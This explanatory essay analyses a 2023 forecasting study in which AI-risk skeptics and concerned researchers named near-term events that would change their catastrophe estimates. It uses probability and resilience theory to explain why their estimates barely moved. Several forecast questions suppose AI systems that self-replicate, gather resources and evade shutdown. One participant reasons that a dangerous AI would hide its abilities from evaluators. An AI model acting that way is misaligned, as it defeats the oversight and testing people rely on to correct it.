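# Why AI risk estimates stay put: resilience, entrenchment or undiagnostic evidence

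## What did the two camps say would change their minds?

An AI risk estimate is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence causing human extinction, or a comparable disaster, by a certain date. Informed people's estimates for 2100 range from far below 0.1% to above 50%, and argument has done little to close the gap. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate they are, recruited 22 people from the two ends of this range and asked them which events before 2030 would most change their estimates. On the whole, they expected their estimates to change very little. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the forecasts and the reasoning behind them in 2024, and *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

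People who expect their risk estimates to stay about the same might already know a great deal, or they might just be stubborn. Telling these apart takes a little probability theory.

### How a probability should move

A figure like 25% for the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes something. It can't be a frequency, because the century happens only once. Such numbers can usually be checked against a forecaster's track record. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about a quarter of the things they call 25% likely will happen. No such record exists for forecasts about 2100. Most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years.

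A conditional probability is the estimate someone would give if they learned that something else was true. To be consistent, a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would give after learning each possible outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is.

Take a participant whom the researchers call Riley (all the names are aliases). Riley put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 30%. Riley also saw a 20% chance that by 2030 at least three of five prominent AI safety researchers would say they had halved their own estimates, and in that case would come down to 15%. Those three numbers fix a fourth. If the researchers don't halve their estimates, Riley has to go up to 33.75%, because

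0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 33.75% = 3% + 27% = 30%.

So Riley will probably end up slightly more worried but may end up much less worried, and the two possibilities balance exactly. If Riley instead expected, on average, to be more worried by 2030, Riley would already have a reason to be more worried today. The rule allows a person to expect large swings or hardly any, and the swings in this study were very small.

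Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely each candidate event was, and what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it happened. They then used the rule to calculate what the estimate would be if the event didn't happen, as in Riley's example.

### The 2023 study

The institute ran the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree first show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and then try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The study followed a much larger tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in that tournament did not materially move either side.

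Eleven participants were "skeptics". All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and stood out there for the quality of their reasoning and for being easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and the other two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well. The institute expected them to give a figure above 10%. It found them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then searching more widely. Several also had good public forecasting records.

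"Skeptic" is a slightly misleading label. The median skeptic thought it 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, two percentage points higher than the concerned group's median. Several skeptics described themselves as worried about AI. One, Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The groups disagreed about the risk of existential catastrophe, which the study defined strictly as either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They also disagreed on a looser question, whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The median was 32% for the concerned and 1% for the skeptics, so the dispute is not only about whether a few people would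 survive.

The work took eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Most of the discussion took place in writing on a private forum, but every two weeks each participant also had an hour-long video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, the two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes together. Staff moderated about 35 of the calls.

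In this study, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of catastrophe by 2100. A good crux has a reasonable chance of surprising the person, and would change their estimate a lot if it did. An event that would alarm everyone but almost certainly won't happen is a poor crux, which Rosenberg and colleagues call a "red flag". The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 quick questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and four in-depth ones that took about an hour. All resolve by 2030 except an in-depth question about explosive economic growth by 2070.

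By the end, the skeptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%. The medians moved slightly closer, but three of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI that spring, not anything a skeptic had told them. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The two groups' estimates never overlapped, and at the end the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

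### The answers

The table gives six of the questions. Its figures can be compared with the starting medians of 25% for the concerned and 0.1% for the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe estimate if it happens | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: catastrophe estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators conclude that AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
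| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year or more | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

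Each figure is a group median, so the figures in a row can come from different people and need not follow the averaging rule that applies to each person's answers. The estimates also reflect both what an event would cause and what people would learn from it. If governments passed strict AI laws, for instance, the laws might lower the risk, but governments' belief that they were needed could be a sign of greater danger. Most participants seem to have considered both.

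Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. For the concerned, these were alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If those researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Gus explained why: "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating". The skeptics gave more weight to superforecasters, but even if the median superforecaster came to put the probability of extinction at 5% or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise only to 1%.

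Rosenberg and colleagues rate the question about independent evaluators as the best they found for bringing the camps together, though they expect it to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite camps. The evaluator named in the question is METR (called ARC Evals at the time of the study), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A positive finding would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten. The skeptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk, and this would be a demonstration. But they gave it a 1% chance, so it adds little to the change they expected. The concerned would learn mostly from a negative result, as several more years of progress without such abilities would lower their median to about 23%. They were divided on a positive finding. Some would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, while others would be reassured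 that somebody was testing well enough to catch it.

The war question moved the concerned more than almost any other question on the list, even though it doesn't mention AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who co-wrote the study, suggested that this was because a great-power war could set off a crash program to build more powerful AI.

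Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including some on common topics of public debate about AI, such as faster US growth, a legal requirement to test AI models before release, the issue becoming partisan, and AI writing hit apps and respectable review articles. A seemingly more pointed question also did poorly. It asked whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models adopting "convergent" subgoals, such as gathering resources, that would help with almost any larger aim. Both camps thought the underlying idea mattered, but two members of the concerned camp criticized the question. Ume thought such results would be easy to produce and so wouldn't mean much, and Wesley complained that everything depended on who was judging.

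### Had they simply not listened to each other?

The study set out to test first whether the disagreement came from too little contact with opposing views, as readers of the 2022 tournament had argued. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI extinction, and that a couple of months' discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, wasn't enough to absorb them. Other readers suspected instead that the experts spent too much time among people who agreed with them. If either was right, more and better contact should have brought the estimates closer.

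The participants had contact with the other camp, and their estimates hardly moved. There is also some direct evidence that the two camps understood each other. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing every human is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned attributed all of these arguments to them in nearly the same words. The skeptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned see rapid progress, an unsolved technical problem and companies with strong incentives to cut corners.

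The skeptics' summary of the concerned camp's case didn't match it perfectly. The concerned argued that survival also needs many things to go right, so catastrophe is the default and safety is unlikely. The skeptics' summary left that out. Instead, the skeptics argued much more often than the concerned did that when the stakes are this high, even an unlikely disaster deserves preparation. That is a reason to act on a small probability but not to raise it, so a skeptic could accept the argument completely and stay at 0.1%.

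Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because they judged for themselves that the summaries matched, and listing someone's arguments is a fairly weak test of understanding them. They also didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, only what they thought of the other group in general. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned were satisfied with the other side, while one skeptic and three concerned were not. Some participants complained that their opponents misread them or had the facts wrong.

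The test was also lopsided, because the skeptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned, had a reading list on the case for concern, and had three question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. This makes it unlikely that these skeptics had never properly heard the argument, but it is weaker evidence about whether the concerned had taken in the skeptics' case. The skeptics were also hard to persuade from the start, since they had already finished one tournament on the subject with estimates below 1%.

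Eight weeks may have been too short. When Rodriguez raised the earlier complaints about engagement, Karger replied that critics can say this of any study, and that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. He rejects the explanation but grants that "readers may disagree". Adversarial collaborations seldom end in conversion anyway. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars looking back on their own collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated. Those scholars often had new experimental results to argue over. The 2023 participants mostly had each other's arguments, many of which they must have known already, and it's not clear that hearing a familiar argument again should change anyone's mind much.

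If inattention explains little, four explanations remain. The estimates may be resilient, meaning each side already has so much relevant evidence that a few more facts shouldn't change its estimate much. The events of this decade may be undiagnostic, meaning they are about as likely whether or not the world is heading for catastrophe, so nobody should learn much from them. The camps may hold different worldviews (general commitments about which evidence and authorities to trust) and so draw different lessons from the same event. Or the participants may be entrenched, with motives, identity or habit keeping their numbers where they are.

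Measurement problems may also explain part of the result. People found these conditional questions hard, and some of their answers varied with how long they spent on them. The researchers asked a quick and an in-depth version of one question, about two separate incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe after such incidents was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, well above their starting estimate, but 17% when they spent an hour.

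## How much of the small expected change is arithmetic and measurement?

Rosenberg and colleagues scored every question by its "value of information", a measure of how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. The highest possible score is very low for someone who starts near zero, so the skeptics were bound to get small scores. The measure also makes moderate changes look tiny. These effects explain some of the result, and it's worth working out how much before attributing the rest to stubbornness or wisdom.

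### How the measure works

The measure starts from a way of grading forecasts called the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose someone believes a probability q today and, after learning something, believes p. If p is right, keeping the old belief would cost them, on average,

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

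in log score. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two beliefs are the same, and for small changes it grows with the square of the distance between them. The value of information of a yes-or-no question is the average of this cost over the two answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

value = P(yes) × D(estimate if yes, estimate now) + P(no) × D(estimate if no, estimate now).

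The study's example is an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would go up to 28%. By the averaging rule, she must otherwise come down to 15.7%. In base-10 logarithms, the first move counts for 0.00797 and the second for 0.00267, so the question is worth

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

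to her, which matches the published figure. The formula also reproduces the published value for a real participant. Riley's answers about the five safety researchers come to 0.0064.

The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Its value is the entropy of the current estimate q, −q × log(q) − (1 − q) × log(1 − q), a standard measure of uncertainty that peaks at 50% and falls to zero at either end. This maximum is about 0.24 at the concerned group's starting median of 25%, and about 0.0034 at the skeptics' 0.1%, roughly 70 times lower. Alice's maximum is 0.217, so her question scores 2.1% on "percent of maximum". McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interpret this percentage as the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

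Alice's views aren't fixed, even though that 2.1% is small. She expects the answer to her question to move her estimate up eight points or down about four, an average of 5.6 points, which is more than a quarter of the estimate. Learning the truth outright would move it 32 points on average, so her question achieves 17.5% of the possible movement when measured by distance. Most of the difference between 2.1% and 17.5% comes from the squaring, which matters when reading the study's percentages.

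Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many participants had very low estimates, and a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw measure gives the first change a lower score than the second, 0.00017 against 0.0015. Dividing each score by the person's maximum reverses the order, to 4.9% against 0.8%. This is a good reason to prefer percent of maximum when comparing the camps.

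The gap between the two groups depends heavily on whether value is measured raw or as a percent of the maximum. For the question about independent evaluators, the concerned group's median raw value is 0.0032 and the skeptics' is 0.76 millionths, more than 4,000 times smaller. As a percent of the maximum, the medians are 1.35% and 0.90%. The different maximums can account for a factor of roughly 70. Most of the rest arises because the median skeptic by raw value is a different person from the median skeptic by percentage.

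Participants also differed in which questions mattered to them. If each person could learn only the answer to their own best question, the median concerned participant would get 5.3% of their maximum and the median skeptic 9.5%. By this measure, the skeptics expect to learn more than the concerned do. A skeptic whose risk estimate is 1% would get about 9.5% from a question about an event with a 20% chance of happening, if the event would raise their estimate to 3.4% and its absence would lower it to 0.4%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because choosing each person's best score from a long list of hasty answers also selects some errors that happened to raise the score. Even so, they suggest that participants thought some evidence could change their estimates.

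It is hard to say whether 5% or 10% is a lot, because Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had used the measure on forecasting questions about AI. McCaslin and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They interviewed 24 experts and forecasters to produce new questions about AI extinction risk, and had eight superforecasters rate the questions. The best question resolving by 2030, about AI systems doing things like freezing people's assets or keeping them from voting, averaged 3.55% of maximum. The five best of the popular AI questions they took from forecasting websites scored between 0.13% and 0.28%. A few percent seems to be about the highest score that single near-term questions on this subject have reached.

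### What a low estimate rules out

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently believe they have more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. Today's estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of their possible later estimates, none of which can be below zero. A 10% chance of reaching 1% would contribute the full 0.1% to that average, so their later estimate would have to be zero in every other case.

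The same limit applies to any low probability. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of someone whose forecast is one in a million, who can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 0.1%. One skeptic in the 2023 study, who had started at 0.000001%, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then concluded from this that the forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

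So the skeptics' not expecting to become alarmed isn't evidence that they were closed-minded, because if they had expected it, they would have been alarmed already. The rule doesn't make them right, though. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) sets out a general version, in which a probability rarely grows to a large multiple of its starting value, and adds that this guarantee holds only if the starting value deserves belief. If someone starts too low, the same mathematics makes the evidence that would correct them look very improbable in advance.

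The skeptics' answers were also not close to this limit. On the evaluator question, the median skeptic gave a 1% chance to a finding that would raise their risk estimate to 1%. If one person with an estimate of 0.1% had given both answers, the finding would account for 0.01 points of that estimate, a tenth of what coherence allows. That person could have raised either answer to 5% without contradicting themselves. The limit explains why the changes are small in absolute terms, but not why they are small compared with the limit.

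### Where does the 5% come from?

The headline figure uses another measure, "value of discrimination", which compares how far apart two people's estimates are now with how far apart they should expect them to be once they know the answer to a question. The value is positive if they should expect the answer to narrow the gap, and negative if they should expect it to widen the gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. When the pairs are ranked by the share of their disagreement that the evaluator question would remove, the median pair is Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

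| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Since the two disagree about how likely the finding is, the researchers needed a compromise probability. They averaged the pair's odds (using the geometric mean), which gives 22.17%. In plain percentage points, the expected gap is then

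0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

about one point less than today, or 4.6% of the gap.

The published figure is 5.35% because the study also measures disagreement logarithmically. Its measure, D(a, b) + D(b, a), adds up what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's view if the other were right. For Blake and Yael this is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a positive finding and 0.401 otherwise. The weighted average of the last two is 0.466, a little over 5% below the current value. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe the result as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, but they seem to have calculated this by taking 5.35% off 22.7 rather than by averaging the two possible gaps. The two methods give similar results, so "about 5%" is fair for either.

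A positive finding would widen the gap between this pair by 7.6 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. That adds 1.7 points to the expected gap. If the evaluators find nothing, the gap narrows by 3.5 points, which takes 2.7 off the expected gap. All of the net convergence therefore comes from the case where nothing is found, and almost all of it is Yael's estimate falling. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two sides would move in the same direction by different amounts rather than meet in the middle.

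The result also depends on whose probability we use. Yael thinks the finding is 31.5% likely, and at that probability Yael's estimate must average out to 22.9%, where it started. Blake's estimate barely moves in any case, so Yael should expect the gap to stay almost the same. Blake thinks the finding is only 15% likely and should expect Yael's estimate to fall to about 21.1% on average, which would close 8% of the gap. The 5% figure is a compromise between these two expectations.

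Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove a more general result in *Information Validates the Prior*. Under certain conditions, when two people start from different beliefs, each expects better information to bring the other, on average, closer to their own starting view. The theorem assumes that the two agree on what each piece of evidence would mean, which Blake and Yael don't, but the pattern still appears. Blake expects Yael's estimate to fall, and Yael expects Blake's to rise, though only from 0.200% to 0.204%. Much of the convergence that a skeptic expects from this question comes from expecting to be proved right.

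This pair is also not typical. The evaluator question, in its quick or in-depth version, was the most promising for 49 of the 121 pairs. It would make no difference for many of the others, and a few would end up further apart.

Convergence could mathematically be much higher than this. Rosenberg and colleagues invent an example in which Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI set off explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would fall below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Resolving that single question would remove about 99% of their disagreement, even though Alice starts very low, because Bob's estimate can fall. The real participants had no such question. They disagreed about what would happen by 2030, but finding out would leave most of their disagreement about 2100 in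 place.

### Did the skeptics think the events unlikely, or irrelevant?

A question can be worth little to someone either because they think the event almost certainly won't happen or because it would barely change their estimate if it did. Two skeptics' answers about the evaluators show the difference. Kim gave the finding a 0.1% chance but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.02% to 5% if it happened, a 250-fold increase, writing that "An AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing." Blake gave the finding a 15% chance but would have raised their risk estimate only from 0.20% to 0.22%.

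If Kim's low score reflects a forecast about the next few years, events can show that forecast to be wrong, and Kim has said what would follow. But Blake's score reflects a judgment that the finding would mean very little, and the finding wouldn't correct that judgment.

Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' scores, keeping the changes that the skeptics said each answer would cause but weighting them by the concerned group's probabilities for the events. This estimates how much the concerned group should expect the skeptics to move. For the evaluator question, the skeptics' median value rises about 120-fold, from 0.76 millionths to 91 millionths, and the question moves from eighth to second on their list. The value of the in-depth question about two escalating AI disasters rises almost 60-fold. On questions like these, the skeptics' scores were low mostly because they were confident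 that the events wouldn't happen.

The 120-fold rise comes from people more like Kim, who had put very low probabilities on something they would take very seriously. Not every skeptic would respond this way. Blake's own score for the evaluator question is about 0.75 millionths, very close to the original median, and replacing Blake's 15% with the concerned group's median of 25% raises it only to about 1.2 millionths.

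For 17 of the 37 questions, the skeptics' median value stays at zero under either set of probabilities. These include questions about a conflict between China and Taiwan and about AI robotics good enough to assemble a complicated model car. The clearest case is whether AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. The median skeptic gave that a 70% chance, slightly higher than the concerned group's 65%, so neither the ceiling nor a low probability can explain the zero. The median skeptic didn't think the answer had any bearing on the risk of catastrophe.

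The reverse calculation shows how much the skeptics should expect the concerned to move. With the skeptics' probabilities, the value of the evaluator question to the concerned falls from 0.0032 to 0.0018. The skeptics think an evaluator will probably find nothing, which would make the concerned slightly less worried. A finding would change the concerned group's estimates more, but the skeptics consider it unlikely, so it gets little weight in the calculation.

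### How far can the numbers be trusted?

With 11 people in each group, one unusual participant can change a median noticeably, and as few as five people in the concerned group answered some of the quick questions. To test how much the rankings depended on chance, Rosenberg and colleagues used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the original participants, allowing repeats, and ranking the questions again each time. The concerned group's top few questions were largely stable. The skeptics' top question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the new samples, but most of the order lower down their list was due to chance. The bootstrap can't correct for how the institute found the participants, since it only resamples those who took part.

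The calculated estimates for events not happening are another weak point, since a small error in any of a participant's own answers can carry over into them. This matters for the headline figure because all of the net convergence between Blake and Yael comes from the case where nothing is found. If Yael had said 28% instead of 30.5% after a positive finding, the calculated estimate after a negative one would have been about 20.6% instead of 19.4%, and the question would have closed only 3.1% of the gap, measured in percentage points. Probably no one can tell 28% from 30.5% when imagining their own future opinion, and some answers changed a lot when people had an hour to think instead of ten minutes.

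Outright contradictions were rare. Of 647 sets of answers, the researchers dropped six because the numbers couldn't all be true, and seven more because they implied certainty about catastrophe or safety if the event didn't happen. But people whose numbers are consistent may still not react as they said they would.

A more serious limitation is that the study asked about one event at a time. By 2030, people will know the answers to nearly all the questions, and the 5% is an estimate for only one of them. Adding up the percentages wouldn't give the total. Some questions overlap, since if evaluators find AI evading shutdown, it's also more likely that AI is writing better AI without permission. Other events might matter much more in combination. A skeptic might not worry about a dangerous ability or a weak government response alone, but could worry if one followed the other. McCaslin and colleagues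 asked their superforecasters about combinations of four events, but nobody asked the 2023 participants anything similar. Their answers therefore can't establish that the two camps will be nearly as far apart in 2030 as they were in 2023.

People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues, who credit Alex Lawsen with the suggestion, give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI might picture it holding out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't might picture an incident that barely meets the definition. The two could then give very different answers even if they would react the same way to any actual incident.

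This very likely happened with the evaluator question. Under its rules, tests that closely simulate real conditions count, and the evaluators decide what is effective. Blake pictured evaluators pressing a model, in artificial conditions, into behavior that might hint at a problem, and said a model would be far less likely to do these things unprompted in the real world. Kim pictured a virus that nobody could hunt down, but said everything depended on whether the result was real or a toy demonstration. Ume, one of the concerned, reasoned that a dangerous AI would be unlikely to reveal such abilities in a test, so a positive finding would most likely come from a safe AI that was cooperating, and Ume's estimate would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Kim and Ume would move in opposite directions on the same answer, even though they might agree completely about what any particular test result meant.

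## Are the estimates stable because they rest on strong evidence?

If the participants' estimates were resilient, what they already knew largely explains why their expected changes were small. Philosophers understand fairly well how an estimate becomes stable in this way.

### One number, different amounts of evidence

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes observed that new evidence may push a probability up or down but always adds to its "weight", the amount of evidence behind it. Karl Popper later based the paradox of ideal evidence on this. Steglich-Petersen, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Doxastic Resilience*, illustrates the paradox with a coin that a cardsharp left behind. You suspect that the coin is biased but have no idea which way, so you give heads a 50% chance. You toss it 90 times and get 45 heads. Your answer is still 50%, although you now know far more about the coin.

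A common solution comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who wrote about resilience in 1977. What you have already learned affects how far the next few tosses should move your estimate. Suppose you began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely. With no earlier tosses, five heads in a row should move your estimate of the chance of heads from 50% to 86%. After the 90 tosses, the same five heads should move it only to 53%. In 2005 another philosopher, James Joyce, distinguished the balance of the evidence for and against, which determines the estimate, from the weight of the evidence, which determines how firmly the estimate stays put.

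Resilience also depends on how much you trust your source. In an example from Andy Egan and Adam Elga (2005), you remember that the person across the room is named Sarah, then hear someone who gets names right 95% of the time call her Kate. If your memory for names is 99% reliable, you should still be 84% sure that she is Sarah, because dividing your odds of 99 to 1 by the speaker's 19 to 1 leaves about 5 to 1. If your memory is 90% reliable, you start with odds of only 9 to 1 and should drop to 32%, so a nine-point difference in initial confidence grows to 52 points.

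Steglich-Petersen extends the idea to doubts about one's own reasoning. Two jurors hear that 5% of a town's taxis are blue, and that a witness who gets the color right 80% of the time saw a blue taxi leave the scene of an accident. Both calculate a 17% chance that the taxi was blue. One juror knows probability theory well, while the other barely remembers the formula and suspects a mistake. The unsure juror has no reason to go up rather than down, so can stay at 17%. But if the prosecutor then produces a trace of blue paint, the unsure juror should move further than the expert. Similarly, when someone else reads the evidence differently, you should move further toward their reading the less you trust your own.

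In *Doxastic resilience*, a University of Leeds thesis, Donskov (2026) argues that people whose beliefs are not resilient should expect new evidence to be valuable. The participants in the 2023 study mostly expected each answer to be worth little to them, but this doesn't establish that their beliefs were resilient.

### Three people at 10%

Take three invented people who each give a 10% chance that the next part from a factory will be faulty. Lena has the equivalent of ten parts to go on, one of them faulty. Mark has the equivalent of a thousand, a hundred of them faulty. Statisticians write these beliefs as Beta(1, 9) and Beta(100, 900). Someone at Beta(a, b) puts the chance of a fault at a/(a + b), adds one to a after seeing a faulty part, and adds one to b after seeing a sound one. A single faulty part therefore takes

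Lena from 1/10 to 2/11, or 18.2%, and

Mark from 100/1,000 to 101/1,001, or 10.1%.

Lena moves about 90 times as far as Mark.

Nina's 10% is a guess, and she knows no more about the factory than Lena does. Instead of a part, she sees the green delivery van. The van's color is unrelated to faults (its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that a green van is equally probable either way), so Nina stays at exactly 10%. Her estimate looks even steadier than Mark's, but one faulty part would move it at least as far as it would move Lena's.

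So a small expected change is a sign of resilience only if the evidence is known to be relevant. *Credal resilience*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, leaves out this condition. It defines resilience by how much someone expects a belief to change in response to new evidence, so Nina's guess would count as very resilient as long as she expected to see only vans.

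Someone with very little evidence can get a score of about 1% on the percent-of-maximum measure, even from a plainly relevant observation. Suppose Lena wants to predict whether a part will be faulty, and can first inspect one other part from the same factory. Her score for that inspection is about 1.1%, which falls between the two camps' median scores for the question about independent evaluators. Mark's score for the same inspection is about 7,000 times lower. The participants' scores are too high to suggest that anyone had Mark's kind of evidence.

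### The case for resilience

The skeptics spent a lot of time on the question over two studies, and they drew on a long record of technological change. Blake pointed out that people had often wrongly predicted the death of an old technology because they underestimated how attached its users were. Ash argued that anything new that will be widely available by 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023. Others mentioned earlier fears about technology, such as the Y2K bug. Humanity has also survived for hundreds of thousands of years. A record with this many cases could, in principle, support a belief as firm as Mark's.

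Many of the concerned had worked on AI risk professionally. Stella argued that many very competent people had tried to solve the technical problems of AI safety and had made little progress, which is some evidence that the problems are hard. Xander cited a tenfold improvement in AI's efficiency every two years, with another tenfold gain from increased spending. The concerned also had their own historical evidence, the species that died out after humans arrived. Five of the eleven ended the study with exactly their starting estimate, in a spring when GPT-4 had just come out and governments were beginning to respond to it.

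Strong evidence could explain why each camp stayed where it was, but it makes the gap between them harder to explain. Suppose a skeptic's 0.1% were Beta(1, 999) and a concerned participant's 25% were Beta(250, 750), so that each had the equivalent of a thousand separate observations. If they shared all their evidence and both accepted it as relevant, they would add up their counts and agree on 251/2,000, or 12.55%. The participants discussed their evidence for eight weeks and did not come close to agreeing on a figure. If both camps had strong evidence, each must have thought that most of the other's had little to do with the question.

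At least one of them would then be wrong about how much relevant evidence it had. Humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years is strong evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but perhaps very weak evidence about the risk from machines more capable than people. Past extinctions may be equally weak evidence about what AI would do. Similarly, if Mark had inspected his thousand parts at a different factory that had little in common with this one, he might know no more about this one than Lena does.

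### How firm were the numbers?

The participants didn't claim to have evidence like Mark's. Stella called her figure a very rough "back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus said long-term forecasts of this kind are very unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues report that forecasters often described their numbers as extremely speculative and said they had low confidence in them.

Some of this may be ordinary modesty. But if they meant it, they were like the unsure juror, who can keep the same number but should be ready to move a long way on relevant evidence and some way toward a competent person who disagrees. Most of them expected to move little on any one question and moved little toward the other camp. That would be consistent only if they thought the questions weren't very relevant and their opponents' judgment deserved little weight.

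Individual estimates also moved more than the steady medians suggest. Only one of the eleven skeptics finished with the number they started with, and another changed theirs only to correct a typo. Of the other nine, five at least doubled or halved their estimates. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, for example, and another from 0.1% to 0.02%. These changes are tiny in percentage points but large relative to the estimates.

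Some of their reasons were weak. One skeptic worked through a series of questions about the steps to catastrophe and got an answer about a hundred times lower than their existing estimate of 0.2%. They then cut the estimate to 0.1%, explaining that they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting zero. Another doubled a forecast because most people's were higher. This is sensible for someone with little evidence of their own, but Mark would have no reason to do it.

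The skeptic who started at 0.000001% had the least settled estimate of all. This person multiplied the forecast by ten after seeing an even chance of having to raise it later. That correction would have been right if they had expected the later change to raise the original figure 19-fold, since half of 19 plus half of 1 is 10, but they gave no such figure. They later raised the forecast about another tenfold, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". An estimate this close to zero is an extreme case, so it would be unfair to judge a skeptic at 0.5% by it. Still, this person had apparently not considered how the next few years might change their forecast until they were on a call about it.

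More time also changed what people said they would conclude from particular events. In the ten-minute version of the question, six of the eight concerned participants who answered said the two escalating AI disasters would make them more worried, and two said less worried. In the hour-long version, three of the seven said more worried and four said less, so the median participant would not have become more worried.

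We shouldn't attribute all of this to the extra thought. People usually describe the question as being about deaths, but economic damage could also count, even if nobody died. The first disaster had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second, within three years of the first, had to kill 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. The longer version added clarifications, such as that drones in the war in Ukraine and falls in share prices would not count, so people may have pictured different events. There were also only seven answers, ranging from 6% to 90%, so the median is just one person's view.

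The skeptics' median for the same disasters also changed, from 0.32% in the quick version to 1.30% in the longer one. The researchers asked the evaluator question in both versions too, and the skeptics' median after a positive finding went from 0.25% to 1%, while the concerned group's went from 20% to 25%. Different numbers of people answered each version, which probably accounts for some of the differences. Still, the differences show that participants had only a rough idea of how they would react, so their prediction that they would react very little is weak evidence that their estimates would have stayed about the same. The differences don't show that participants' overall estimates were unstable, because these figures are estimates of what they would think after a particular event.

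### Resilient to argument but not to events

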